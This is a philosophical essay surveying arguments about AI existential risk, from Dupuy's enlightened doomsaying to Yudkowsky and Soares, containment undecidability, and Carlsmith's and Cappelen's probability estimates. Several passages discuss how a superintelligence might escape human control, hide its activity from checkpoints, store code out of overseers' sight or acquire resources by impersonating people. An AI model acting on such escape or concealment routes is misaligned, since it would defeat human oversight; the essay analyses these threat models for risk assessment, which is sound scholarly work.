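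Anders also thought that people can now cause far more harm than they can imagine or mourn. He retold the story of Noah to make this point, and Dupuy's *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* quotes his version at length. Noah is tired of announcing a flood that nobody takes seriously, so he puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only someone mourning a child or a wife may wear. A crowd asks him who has died. He answers that they themselves have died, and that it happened tomorrow. He is mourning them today because nobody will be left to do it afterwards. That evening, a carpenter knocks on his door and offers to help build an ark, "so that it may become false".

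### Enlightened doomsaying

Dupuy builds a theory of time on this parable, beginning with the observation that people often fail to believe what they know. Scientists had warned about global warming for decades, and he thinks governments failed to act because the disaster did not seem real to them, not because the science was uncertain. The philosopher Henri Bergson recalled that before August 1914 a war with Germany seemed to him both probable and impossible. When the war came, he was amazed at how easily it had become real.

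Dupuy blames the way we picture time. We usually imagine the future as a decision tree, where each choice takes us down one branch. He calls this *occurring time*. A catastrophe is then one branch among many, and since no branch is real until we reach it, it is easy not to fear it. If people prevent the catastrophe, their efforts look unnecessary because it never happened. Jonas thought it would be very unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards, because "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming".

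In *projected time*, there is only one future, and it forms a loop with the past. People act on what they expect, and their actions bring about the future they expected. A forecaster therefore has to find a *fixed point*, a forecast that comes true once people have reacted to it. Dupuy's best example is French economic planning under Pierre Massé. The planners consulted widely and then described a future attractive enough for people to want and credible enough for them to act on, and people's actions helped to bring it about.

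A prophecy of doom seems to have no fixed point. In *Diabolical Diagramming*, Shores (2022) uses the story of Jonah, which appears in several of Dupuy's works, to explain the problem. God orders Jonah to tell the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days. They repent, God spares them, and Jonah's prophecy turns out to be false. Dupuy thinks Jonah had run away at the start to avoid making a false prophecy.

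Jonah's problem does not arise if time branches, because a warning is then only a prediction of what will happen if nobody acts. In the same way, a radio station reports a traffic jam so that drivers will take another road. But such a warning leaves the disaster as one possible future among others, and Dupuy thinks this is why people don't believe in it.

Dupuy therefore looks for a future that is repulsive enough and credible enough to make people prevent it, "barring an accident". If the accident has a small probability ε, then according to Dupuy deterrence works with probability 1 − ε *because* it fails with probability ε. If ε were zero, the future would contain no catastrophe, so people would have nothing to fear and would not act. He holds that the accident is part of the future itself, not just another branch. But that future is partly indeterminate, and he compares it to a quantum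 system that is in two states at once. By indeterminacy he means that the world itself is unsettled, whereas uncertainty would be a gap in our knowledge.

He gives several arguments that our ignorance about catastrophes is more than temporary. Ecosystems can absorb damage for a long time, then collapse without warning when they cross a threshold. Small accidents early in the life of a technology can set its direction permanently. And nobody can predict an event that depends on knowledge nobody has yet. If investors learned the date on which a financial bubble would burst, they would sell at once and the bubble would burst that day instead.

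These arguments show that people can't foresee some events, but an unforeseeable crash could still have a definite date. Dupuy answers that the uncertainty is objective because human finitude is permanent and research can't remove it. The uncertainty is objective in that sense, but it is still a fact about us and doesn't show that the future is unsettled.

### Whether a fixed future can be avoided

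According to Shores, Dupuy requires a theory of time to be consistent and "not true, but useful" for the problem at hand.

Dupuy avoids contradiction by letting truth change over time. Suppose a prophet says on Monday, "By Wednesday, the flood will necessarily have happened," but people build defences and the city stays dry. As Shores reconstructs the theory, the prophet's statement was true on Monday and became false on Wednesday, because in projected time the truth of a claim about what must happen depends on when someone makes it. The statement is therefore never true and false at the same moment.

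This has a serious drawback, though. The flood never happened, so it can't be what made the statement true on Monday. Once the people of the city learn that such a prophecy can be true even if the event it predicts never happens, they lose the reason to fear it that projected time was supposed to give them.

The accident ε has the same problem. On Wednesday, the city is either under water or dry. If it is dry and the future was fixed all along, the flood was never part of that future. If the future was unsettled between the two, it is hard to say how this differs from a tree with two branches. The comparison with quantum mechanics doesn't help, because physicists have experiments that distinguish a particle in two states at once from one whose state they don't know, and nobody has such an experiment for floods or wars.

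Part of Dupuy's idea does not depend on projected time. Suppose that a catastrophe has a probability of 40% if nobody worries about it, and that each percentage point in the official forecast leads people to lower the probability by three points. If the forecasters announce 40%, people remove the danger and the forecast is wrong, like Jonah's. If they announce 0%, nobody does anything and the probability stays at 40%. Only a forecast of 10% is correct, because 40 − 3 × 10 = 10.

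This forecast accounts for its own effects, and the example shows why Dupuy needs ε to be greater than zero. But 10% is an ordinary probability, and the disaster is an ordinary branch of the future that people will probably avoid. So a warning can have a fixed point if that point is a probability and not the catastrophe.

Anders's parable is poor evidence for the remaining claim, that believing in a fixed catastrophe would be useful. The carpenter wants to make the prophecy false, so he must think that he can, and he seems to believe that more than one future is possible. Dupuy himself accepts that people who believed a disaster was inevitable might do nothing, which is one of his reasons for not making the catastrophe itself the fixed point.

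Shores adds that everyone would have to share the same picture of the future, including companies that profit from fossil fuels. Those companies are unlikely to agree, and people who realise this may give up. Dupuy concedes that enlightened doomsaying is "not a blueprint for political action". As far as his arguments go, treating the future as fixed is a way to motivate people, and he has not shown that it works. If a campaigner tells herself that an AI takeover is certain because this helps her work harder against it, she should not report that certainty as her credence, and nobody else should treat it as evidence.

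Dupuy has a better argument that probabilities leave something out. If two thirds of the balls in an urn are black, you should bet on black, and you were right to do so even if you draw a white ball. Moral judgement seems to work differently. Most people think a man who drives home drunk and kills a child has done something worse than an equally drunk man who meets nobody. Philosophers call this "moral luck", and Dupuy thinks that humanity's choice to develop dangerous technology is subject to it. The builders of superintelligence may look like visionaries if it turns out well, but nothing they believed beforehand will excuse them if it doesn't. Later generations may judge them that way, but that judgement can't help anyone decide whether to build the machine, because the two drivers had the same reasons not to drive.

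### What existential risk research leaves out

Hecker's Cambridge dissertation, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (2018), uses Heidegger, Anders and Arendt to examine the research field that grew out of Bostrom's work. Hecker argues that researchers in this field set aside ontological problems about technology, human value and human agency but cannot escape them. Hecker says they treat the future as a technological problem to optimise and judge every future by what technology makes possible.

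The part of Bostrom's definition of existential risk that covers technological stagnation seems to include a society that freely decides to stop developing technology and then flourishes for a million years. Whether that society has failed depends on what human life is for, and risk analysis can't settle that. But a critic could drop this part and still worry about superintelligence for all the other reasons. Hecker devotes the last chapter to AI, where these problems become especially pressing, and concedes that political theory is largely reflective and may not suit the field's practical aims.

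In *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods (2021) attack Bostrom's threshold. In 2002, Bostrom classed genocide as a "local" risk and wrote that, for humankind as a whole, even the worst disasters so far were "mere ripples". Schuster and Woods call this callous and argue that a genocide permanently removes some ways of being human, so it changes the human condition even though the species survives. They quote the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who observes that Indigenous peoples have already endured the ecosystem collapse, relocation and cultural disintegration that others now dread.

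Bostrom could reply that a term for the loss of everything is useful, and that using it doesn't make smaller losses trivial. This is a fair defence of the definition, but not of calling smaller losses "ripples". The objection also applies directly to loss of control, because conquered peoples have lost the power to decide their collective future, some of them permanently, while humanity carried on. Their histories are the closest real cases we have to what people fear from superintelligence, although the conquerors were human.

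In a later chapter, *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, Schuster and Woods complain that nobody in the field explains the word "existential". For existentialist philosophers, to exist as a human being is to be mortal and dependent on others, and to have to make sense of a life without guarantees. Bostrom hopes that advanced technology will free people from these limits, so in their view he wants to "de-existentialize" the human. On superintelligence, they argue that humans do not share a single set of values that engineers could give to a machine, and that whoever built the first superintelligence might dominate everyone else. They also ask who would program a machine to make endless paperclips, which misses the point that even a harmless-looking goal could be dangerous.

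### Ranking dangers

An obvious objection to all these philosophers is that they can't tell anyone which danger to deal with first. Suppose a government has £100 million to divide between preventing engineered pandemics and making AI safe. Jonas's imperative forbids it to cause either disaster, but officials can't use the imperative to work out where the money would do more good. Dupuy could project either or both disasters into the future, and neither would be more fixed than the other. Heidegger would trace both to the same way of seeing, and he wrote that human activity "can never directly counter this danger". To divide the money, officials need to know roughly how likely each disaster is, how bad it would be and how much they can reduce the danger.

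Schuster and Woods object that Bostrom's lists mix immediate problems with hypothetical ones, which makes it harder to prioritize the more urgent and likely calamities. But calling one calamity more likely than another means comparing their probabilities. Schuster and Woods accept something close to this, since they grant that existential thought alone will not stop catastrophes and that we should be able to use "calculative reason" to assess existential risks.

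A follower of Heidegger might answer that the wish to rank dangers is a symptom of the problem, because it treats even the end of humanity as something to manage. That may be true, but officials still have to choose what to spend money on. If they refuse to compare the dangers, they will choose out of habit or in response to lobbying.

These philosophers can still affect the calculation, because it requires a judgement about what a future without human control would be worth. In the earlier example, someone rated life under a kind superintelligence at 90 out of 100, so its takeover destroyed only 8% of the future's expected value. If Jonas persuaded her that people who no longer carry responsibility are not living a genuine human life, she might lower the rating to 5. The takeover would then destroy about 93% of the expected value, with the same probabilities.

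## Arguments that superintelligence makes loss of control unavoidable

Dupuy wanted people to treat a catastrophe as fixed so that they would work to prevent it. Other writers believe that humans really would lose control if anyone built a superintelligence, though they do not claim that anyone will. Some of them base their view on how companies train AI systems, and others on mathematical limits that apply to every computer.

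### If anyone builds it

The best-known claim of this kind is the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by the AI risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Their argument depends on roughly five premises.

1. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, so they cannot choose exactly which goals a system ends up with.
2. A superintelligence would pursue its goals persistently, whether or not it felt anything.
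3. Whatever goals it ended up with, it could almost certainly achieve them better by using the resources that humans need to live.
4. If it came into conflict with humanity, it would win.
5. Developers would get no second attempt, because the first failure would kill everyone.

Therefore, if anyone builds a superintelligence with such methods, everyone dies.

According to the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence *could* have bad goals. Premises 1 and 3 make the stronger claim that training is very unlikely to produce good ones. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a related problem with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Midas got exactly what he asked for, but on Yudkowsky and Soares's account, developers could ask for the right thing and still end up with a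 system that pursues something else.

Soares, in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, is more cautious than the book's title. If people use methods "remotely like the current techniques" to build AI that is smarter than humans, he writes, the "most likely outcome" is that everyone dies. The words about techniques leave open that people could build a superintelligence safely in some other way. "Most likely" turns a certainty into a likelihood, and the most likely of several outcomes can have a probability below 50%. Soares also describes "at least a 10% chance" of extinction as a slightly weaker version of his view. The difference seems large to me*—*

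no: a person who puts the chance at 10% expects humanity to survive.

A conditional also has the advantage that it doesn't depend on how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence. A P(doom), the informal name for someone's credence that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe, does depend on this. Suppose someone is 95% confident in the conditional and 60% confident that somebody will build a superintelligence. If AI could cause a catastrophe only in this way, her P(doom) is 0.95 × 60%, or 57%. If a treaty then cuts the probability of building one to 10%, her P(doom) falls to 9.5%, although a superintelligence would be just as dangerous. The conditional is more useful to people who want to stop anyone from building one, because it identifies what not to do. It also avoids Jonah's problem, since the warning would still be true if everyone heeded it.

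In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes reading the book as an outsider. He is a mathematician who had worried more about climate change, and he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He thought the book was better than he had expected and used it to organise his thoughts, but he says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position. He sorts the debate into layers, starting with the objections that occur to people first, the standard replies, and the answers to those replies. He says that until recently his own objections all came from the first layer.

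Gowers states the danger as a probability, as an undecided reader has to. He reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation.

His main objection in January 2025 was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* makes a similar objection to premise 2. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win and answer that this depends on how you define the word. The essayist replies that whether AI becomes conscious and has wants affects what we should predict.

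Premise 2 is only about behaviour, and the chess engine Stockfish defends its king whether or not it wants anything. But Stockfish does nothing to stop anyone from unplugging the computer, so its persistence in chess is no evidence that it would be persistent elsewhere. The argument therefore depends on how widely a superintelligence would pursue its goals. Consciousness would be relevant if only conscious beings pursued goals in every part of life, but nobody has shown this.

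Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book offers vague theory, parables and analogies instead of the evidence its title implies. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so any argument about one must rely partly on theory. Still, such theory rarely justifies near certainty about five premises at once. If a reader is 90% confident in each premise, given the ones before it, her confidence in all five should be 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

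### What the halting problem rules out

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues look for a limit on control that would hold however people built the machine. They start from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no procedure can do this for every program and input.

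Suppose we had a harm checker, a procedure that always determines correctly whether running a given program on a given input will harm humans. For any program T, we could write a new program that first runs T, cut off from the outside world, and then does something that harms people. The new program would cause harm if T stops, but not if T runs forever. We could therefore use the checker on the new program to determine whether T stops. That would solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do, so no such checker can exist.

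In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues give a more intuitive version, in which an AI contains a copy of the checker and runs it on its own code. If the result is "safe", the AI does something unsafe, and if the result is "unsafe", it behaves safely, so the checker is wrong either way.

No procedure can therefore correctly determine for every program whether it will harm people, but some particular programs can still be shown to be safe. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops will not harm people. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, draws the same distinction for Rice's theorem, which extends the result from harm to any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

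The claim that superintelligence cannot be contained also depends on a demanding definition. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm *and allows it to act otherwise*. A rule that never let the machine act would keep people safe from its actions, but it would not count as containment. Neither would a checker that approved only programs it could prove safe, because it would reject some safe programs along with all the harmful ones.

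Alfonseca and colleagues reply that engineers can verify only restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. They think such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless, because to help with epidemics or poverty it would have to take in the state of the world and be able to run any program. That may be true, but it is a claim about what people would have to give up for safety, which the theorem doesn't establish.

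The theorem applies to ordinary software as well. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't start a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, yet people reasonably use their phones. They doubt that we can assume the same "practical safety" for a superintelligence. This doubt is reasonable because a superintelligence might look for ways around our checks, but that reason doesn't come from computability theory.

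Melo and colleagues conclude that engineers should build AI from parts already proved safe, combined in ways that preserve the proof. A neural network that processes each input in a fixed number of steps always stops, so engineers could test it on every possible input in principle but not in practice, because an input of only 300 bits has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. They could instead check each output as it appears and replace any bad one with a harmless default, which takes less computation. An AI agent that runs in a loop might run forever without producing an output to check, so Melo and colleagues would also force it to stop after a set number of steps.

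This method needs a test for harmful outputs, and they admit that defining one is the main difficulty. An answer may look harmless but cause damage months later. Engineers could therefore prove that a system always passes the test and still be wrong to conclude that it is safe.

Fox also disputes that Rice's theorem settles the question of containment. Someone watching a machine's memory could learn a secret that the machine writes there and then erases, even if it goes on to give an innocent answer. Whether a machine leaks secrets therefore depends on how it works as well as on what it outputs, and Rice's theorem covers only the output. Fox still suspects that no procedure can identify every contained machine. He cites five experiments in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and talked to a human gatekeeper, who let him out in three. These experiments suggest that people make poor gatekeepers,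 but they are not evidence about what an algorithm can decide.

### Whether anyone could control a superintelligence

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, claims that people cannot fully control advanced AI by any method. He thinks that the best they can hope for is "Safer AI" and that partial safety is not enough when the stakes are existential.

Yampolskiy concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, because a solution there would also cover the easier cases. But if control fails in the hardest case, it could still succeed in easier ones. He accepts that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses, and he leaves the cases in between for later work. He also expects technological progress to eventually force people to face the hardest case, which is a prediction about what they will build.

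Yampolskiy quotes an earlier warning by Yudkowsky against declaring the problem impossible. Yudkowsky called this an enormously strong statement, because it covers every possible design for a mind and a single counterexample would refute it. He thought it more likely that the problem is solvable but that nobody will solve it in time. His reason for pessimism differs from Yampolskiy's, and it explains why a claim about current techniques can be much easier to defend than one about every possible superintelligence.

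*Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out, as numbered premises, the case Yampolskiy made in an interview. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that to guarantee safety, people would have to write the most complex software ever made without a single bug and keep it free of bugs for a century or more. A system that modifies itself could also store parts of its code elsewhere, where nobody would inspect them.

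The comparison with perpetual motion is weak, because the laws of physics rule out perpetual motion and no known law rules out permanent control. Control also doesn't require software without bugs, since most bugs would not end it and people can correct many of those that threaten it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* adds that control exists at different levels, so people can lose it at one level and keep it at a more important one. For example, they might be unable to direct each of an AI's decisions but still be able to shut it down.

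Yampolskiy's argument is stronger over the very long run, when loss of control becomes practically certain unless the yearly risk shrinks fast enough. If the probability of permanently losing control were 0.1% every year, it would come to about 10% over a century and more than 99.9% over ten thousand years. But if it were 1% in the first year and then halved every year, the total would never reach 2%. So even a system that nobody can guarantee to be safe might stay under control forever, and we can't infer from the lack of a guarantee whether the risk will shrink fast enough.

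Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, offers a more exact argument about self-modification, partly in answer to Melo and colleagues. He accepts that an algorithm could in principle check a single finite system, although this might take impossibly long. But he argues that no algorithm can always determine whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next rewrites itself. Having a second AI supervise the first would not solve the problem, he argues, because any AI capable of the job would itself need a supervisor. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can keep its safety certificate automatically.

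This is again a result about all systems at once. Engineers could still design a particular system to accept a change only if it comes with a proof that the change preserves safety. The system would have to forgo many harmless improvements, but a simple program could check the proofs, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Gumbau Mezquita describes such measures as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. His argument therefore supports the view that safety requires sacrifices, which a company racing its rivals might refuse to make.

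### Intelligence and power

Yudkowsky and Soares's fourth premise is that a superintelligence would win any conflict with humanity. People often support it by pointing to what humans have done to less intelligent species. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues answer that superior intelligence does not decide such cases. They note that the spread of plants in the Late Devonian changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction that killed many animals more intelligent than any plant.

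This example shows that a species can wipe out others without being intelligent, but it doesn't rule out that far greater intelligence would bring dominance.

The psychologist Steven Pinker raises another objection, which Alexander quotes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker thinks people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that at some point a later model will be more intelligent than humans.

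That is a good answer to anyone who doubts that "more intelligent" means anything, but it doesn't address the point about experiments. A superintelligence that needed to know how a drug affects people after a year might design a better trial than we could, yet it might still have to wait a year for the result.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that safety depends heavily on how much power people let AI systems have.

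Intelligence and power are different, but intelligence helps in acquiring power. Chimpanzees have had as much time as we have and have not built power stations, but humans needed thousands of years and the work of a great many people to build them. Concluding that a superintelligence would dominate people therefore requires the further premise that it could gain power faster than people could notice and take that power away.

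Greater intelligence also helps more in some contests than in others. Even the cleverest player can't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, but a much stronger chess player almost always wins. A struggle for control of the world seems more like chess, because it has far more possible moves than noughts and crosses and people make mistakes. Unlike in chess, though, the less intelligent side could start with nearly all the resources.

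### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

Richards and colleagues accept that a rogue superintelligence could cause human extinction but consider it extremely unlikely, because AI systems need people to supply their energy, chips and data centres. AI could do without us only if mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories all ran automatically. People could intervene at each major step towards such an economy, and at any decision to give AI control over weapons of mass destruction. Until such an economy exists, Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligence to preserve humans because it would need us as much as we need plants for oxygen.

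This comparison gives little reason to expect that humans would keep control. People need plants, but they also cut down forests and breed crops to suit themselves. A superintelligence that depended on human workers would have reason to keep them alive and working, but not to let them make important decisions.

Swoboda and colleagues turn the checkpoints reply into a formal argument. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control over the resources it needs, automate the economy, give it access to dangerous weapons, and fail to shut it down. People could intervene at each checkpoint. The argument's conclusion is that humans can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

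Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoints that come after the creation of a superintelligence unpromising. By definition, it would greatly exceed humans at planning and persuasion, so they think it would probably find ways to get resources without our help. For example, it might make money on financial markets, or impersonate people and shape public opinion. This argument is plausible but depends heavily on the definition. A system can be more persuasive than any human and still fail to persuade a particular guard, especially if the guard has orders not to talk to it.

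Before a superintelligence exists, people can still decide whether to build one. Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer, which Swoboda and colleagues quote, is "don't build one". Yudkowsky and Soares would agree. The advice doesn't contradict their conditional claim, because that claim is only about what happens if people do build a superintelligence.

The later checkpoints do challenge the conditional, but people who can intervene may not do so. They have to recognise a checkpoint when they reach it, agree on what to do, and be willing to give up whatever the next step would bring them. Several checkpoints also protect much less if they all miss the same systems. If five checkpoints each stop half of all dangerous systems and work independently, only about 3% get past all five. But if the same half gets through every time, because those systems are good at hiding what they are doing,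 five checkpoints stop no more systems than one would.

### From a conditional to a probability

Even if building a superintelligence would certainly end human control, people might never build one. Similarly, a woman would almost certainly die if she jumped off a roof, but she may have no intention of jumping. Like Dung, Yudkowsky and Soares would need the further premise that somebody will build a superintelligence to conclude that humanity *will* lose control. They wrote their book to help stop anyone from building one.

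The claim that a superintelligence, if built, would escape human control is also uncertain, and calling the outcome inevitable doesn't change this. Whether a particular fifty-digit number is prime is not a matter of chance, but someone who has only run a quick, fallible test may reasonably be 90% confident that it is. Similarly, it may be a fact that every superintelligence would escape human control, but someone who has only imperfect arguments for this should be less than certain of it.

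Yudkowsky and Soares's argument contains no probabilities, but a reader needs three to estimate the risk that a superintelligence kills everyone. The reader who was 59% confident in all five premises can use that figure as a minimum for her confidence that building a superintelligence would kill everyone, because the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. If she thinks the probability would still be 20% if the argument fails, her overall figure is 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.2, or about 67%. If she also thinks there is an even chance that anyone will build a superintelligence, the probability that one kills everyone is about 34%.

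Such judgements remain necessary even with a mathematical proof. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes some experts who consider loss of control implausible, some who think it likely, and some who see it as a modest risk that deserves attention because of its severity. Presumably they all accept that no program can solve the halting problem, but they disagree about which systems people will build, what goals those systems will have, and whether anyone will stop them in time.

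## How the probability of an AI catastrophe is estimated

There are no past cases of a superintelligence taking control from humans to count, so researchers estimate the probability in three other ways. Some divide the path to catastrophe into steps, assign each step a probability and multiply. Others list the ways humanity could survive and multiply the probabilities that each one fails. The third method is to ask people to estimate the probability directly.

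### Six premises and 5%

The best-known calculation from premises is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which Carlsmith wrote while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that make plans, understand how power would help them carry out those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. They have to excel at only some of these tasks, so they need not be superintelligences. The table gives his credence in each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, and the running product.

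| Premise (by 2070) | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power with a high impact, say more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
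| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5% and called it "highly-unstable". In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. Raising premise 3 alone from 40% to 80% would double the total. Both estimates predate ChatGPT, so they are now of interest mainly for their method.

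The last two rows distinguish the loss of human control from existential catastrophe, which a single P(doom) combines. On these figures, the probability that humans permanently lose control to power-seeking AI by 2070 is 5.4%. Multiplying this by the probability of premise 6 gives the probability of existential catastrophe. Someone who agreed with Carlsmith about everything the machines would do, but thought that life under a kind superintelligence could be nearly as good as a free life, might give premise 6 only 50%. Her probability of existential catastrophe would then be 2.7%.

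Multiplying is correct here only because each credence is conditional on the earlier premises being true. Suppose a reader accepts the first four figures, which multiply to 14%, but at premise 5 asks herself how likely AI is to disempower humanity by 2070, all things considered. If she answers 5.4% and multiplies that by 14%, she gets about 0.7%, which is too low because she has counted her doubts about the first four premises twice.

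Carlsmith cautions that he is attaching subjective probabilities to imprecise claims in an argument with several steps, and he added an appendix on problems that the steps can cause. One problem is that the number of premises can affect the answer, because people are often reluctant to go above 90% for any claim about the future. With six premises at 90% each, the product is 53%. If a critic splits every premise in two and the reader gives 90% to all twelve, the product falls to 28% without any new evidence. In principle, the two halves of a premise should get about 95% each, which multiplies back to 90%, but a person who is asked about twelve claims one at a time will probably not make that adjustment.

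Carlsmith's calculation also leaves out other ways AI could end humanity's prospects, such as people deliberately using it to do so. If his credences are right, the total risk from AI is therefore at least 5%, and could be a good deal higher.

### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne point out that step-by-step arguments for doom are speculative, but any story in which humanity survives is also speculative. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and they describe four ways that could happen.

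- *Technical plateau*: the science proves too hard, so AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans research into AI that powerful.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable any AI whose goals are dangerous.

They raise a challenge to each way of avoiding catastrophe. Recent progress, and the money and talent behind it, are evidence against a technical plateau. A ban would require worldwide agreement, and every party would gain by cheating. Resources are scarce and people plan to keep AI under control, so its goals are likely to conflict with ours. Oversight has to become more reliable as AI grows more powerful, and it may not be possible to keep improving it indefinitely.

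Safety engineers call this a Swiss cheese model. Each layer of protection has holes, and an accident happens only if the holes line up. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the probabilities that the four stories save us,

P(doom) = (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *d*).

Someone who gives each story an even chance arrives at a P(doom) of 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, while someone who gives each a 10% chance arrives at 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Getting below 1% with equal confidence in every story would take roughly 68% confidence in each. Cappelen and his co-authors argue that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident in the survival stories to rule out any significant risk. That seems right for someone equally confident in each story, but an optimist could instead rely on just one. If she is 99% confident in alignment, P(doom) is at most 1% whatever she thinks of the others, so the dispute with her is about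 alignment.

The two decompositions push the answer in opposite directions. A person who assigns 80% to every claim that sounds plausible would get a 26% chance of doom from six premises like Carlsmith's and a 0.16% chance from the four survival stories. A careful reasoner would notice the conflict and revise something. But most people see only one of the lists, so their tendency to agree raises or lowers their estimate depending on whether the author chose to list premises for doom or ways to survive.

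### Stories that fail together

The formula is exact if each probability is conditional on the earlier stories having failed. The figure for oversight should then be the chance that oversight saves us in a world where the science was feasible, nobody enforced a ban and the AI has dangerous goals. That may be much lower than the chance that oversight works in general. If we use general probabilities instead, we have to assume that the stories are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the next one fails.

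Cappelen and colleagues hold that the *challenges* to the four stories are structurally independent, and their descriptions of the challenges support this. The stories could still fail for a common reason. If AI improves very fast, governments have less time to agree on a ban and engineers have less time to work on alignment and oversight.

Such a link can make a large difference. Suppose someone thinks the world is equally likely to be forgiving, with each of the four stories 50% likely to save us, or unforgiving, with each only 10% likely. Her P(doom) is the average of 6.25% and 66%, or about 36%. If she instead averaged first and gave each story 30%, she would get 0.7⁴, or 24%. That figure is too low because the calculation leaves out the evidence that each failed story gives that the world is unforgiving.

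The estimate also depends on what counts as doom. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne include extinction, a drastic reduction of the population over thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. They count as survival what they call "mere loss of control", in which AI rules humanity politically but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Their P(doom) could therefore be low even if humans were almost certain to lose control of their collective future.

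They also consider a period of a few thousand years, whereas Carlsmith stops at 2070. The longer period makes the plateau stories less likely to hold. A ban with a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year has only about a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years.

### What the critics said

Several philosophers wrote responses, which Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answered in the same journal, *Philosophy of AI*.

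Rory Svarc defends the alignment story. He argues that AI systems could have goals that conflict with ours without destroying us, just as states with conflicting goals usually don't destroy each other. He adds that a state that wants power may also care a little about people elsewhere. A reply to Svarc argues that states keep the peace partly through deterrence, which requires rivals of comparable strength, and that humans may have no way to deter a superintelligence. Even among states, it adds, a few thousand years leaves plenty of time for a war that kills everyone. The reply accepts Svarc's general point but says that the original argument never claimed alignment was extremely unlikely to succeed. That argument requires only that the drive for power lower the chance of successful alignment by a few percentage points.

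Leonard Dung, whose own argument for disempowerment by 2100 is built from premises, makes the most damaging criticism of the method. He describes a world with many superintelligences, where those friendly to humans restrain the others. This differs from oversight because humans don't do the restraining. Cappelen and colleagues are willing to add it as a fifth story. If each story is given a probability of 50%, adding the fifth lowers P(doom) from 6.25% to about 3%. At 10% each, P(doom) falls from 66% to 59%. The number of stories therefore affects the result, just as the number of premises does.

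Whether many superintelligences would be safer than one is disputed. Suppose each superintelligence has a 30% chance of being aligned with human interests. If there is only one, humanity has a 30% chance of surviving. If there are thousands and they bargain instead of fighting, the aligned ones end up with about 30% of the resources, and humanity survives on that share. Cappelen and colleagues describe a model of this kind and give reasons to doubt it. The superintelligences might fight, the hostile ones might find it easy to kill us even with aligned ones around, and the aligned ones might be weaker because making them safe reduced their abilities.

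Dung argues more generally that nobody can show that a list of survival stories is complete, so the method gives only an upper bound on the risk. He suggests combining it with an argument from premises, which may provide a lower bound. Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that they overestimate the risk by much. They compare the problem to guessing whether a friend will come to a party by considering illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter. The friend might stay away for some other reason, but the estimate is usually good enough.

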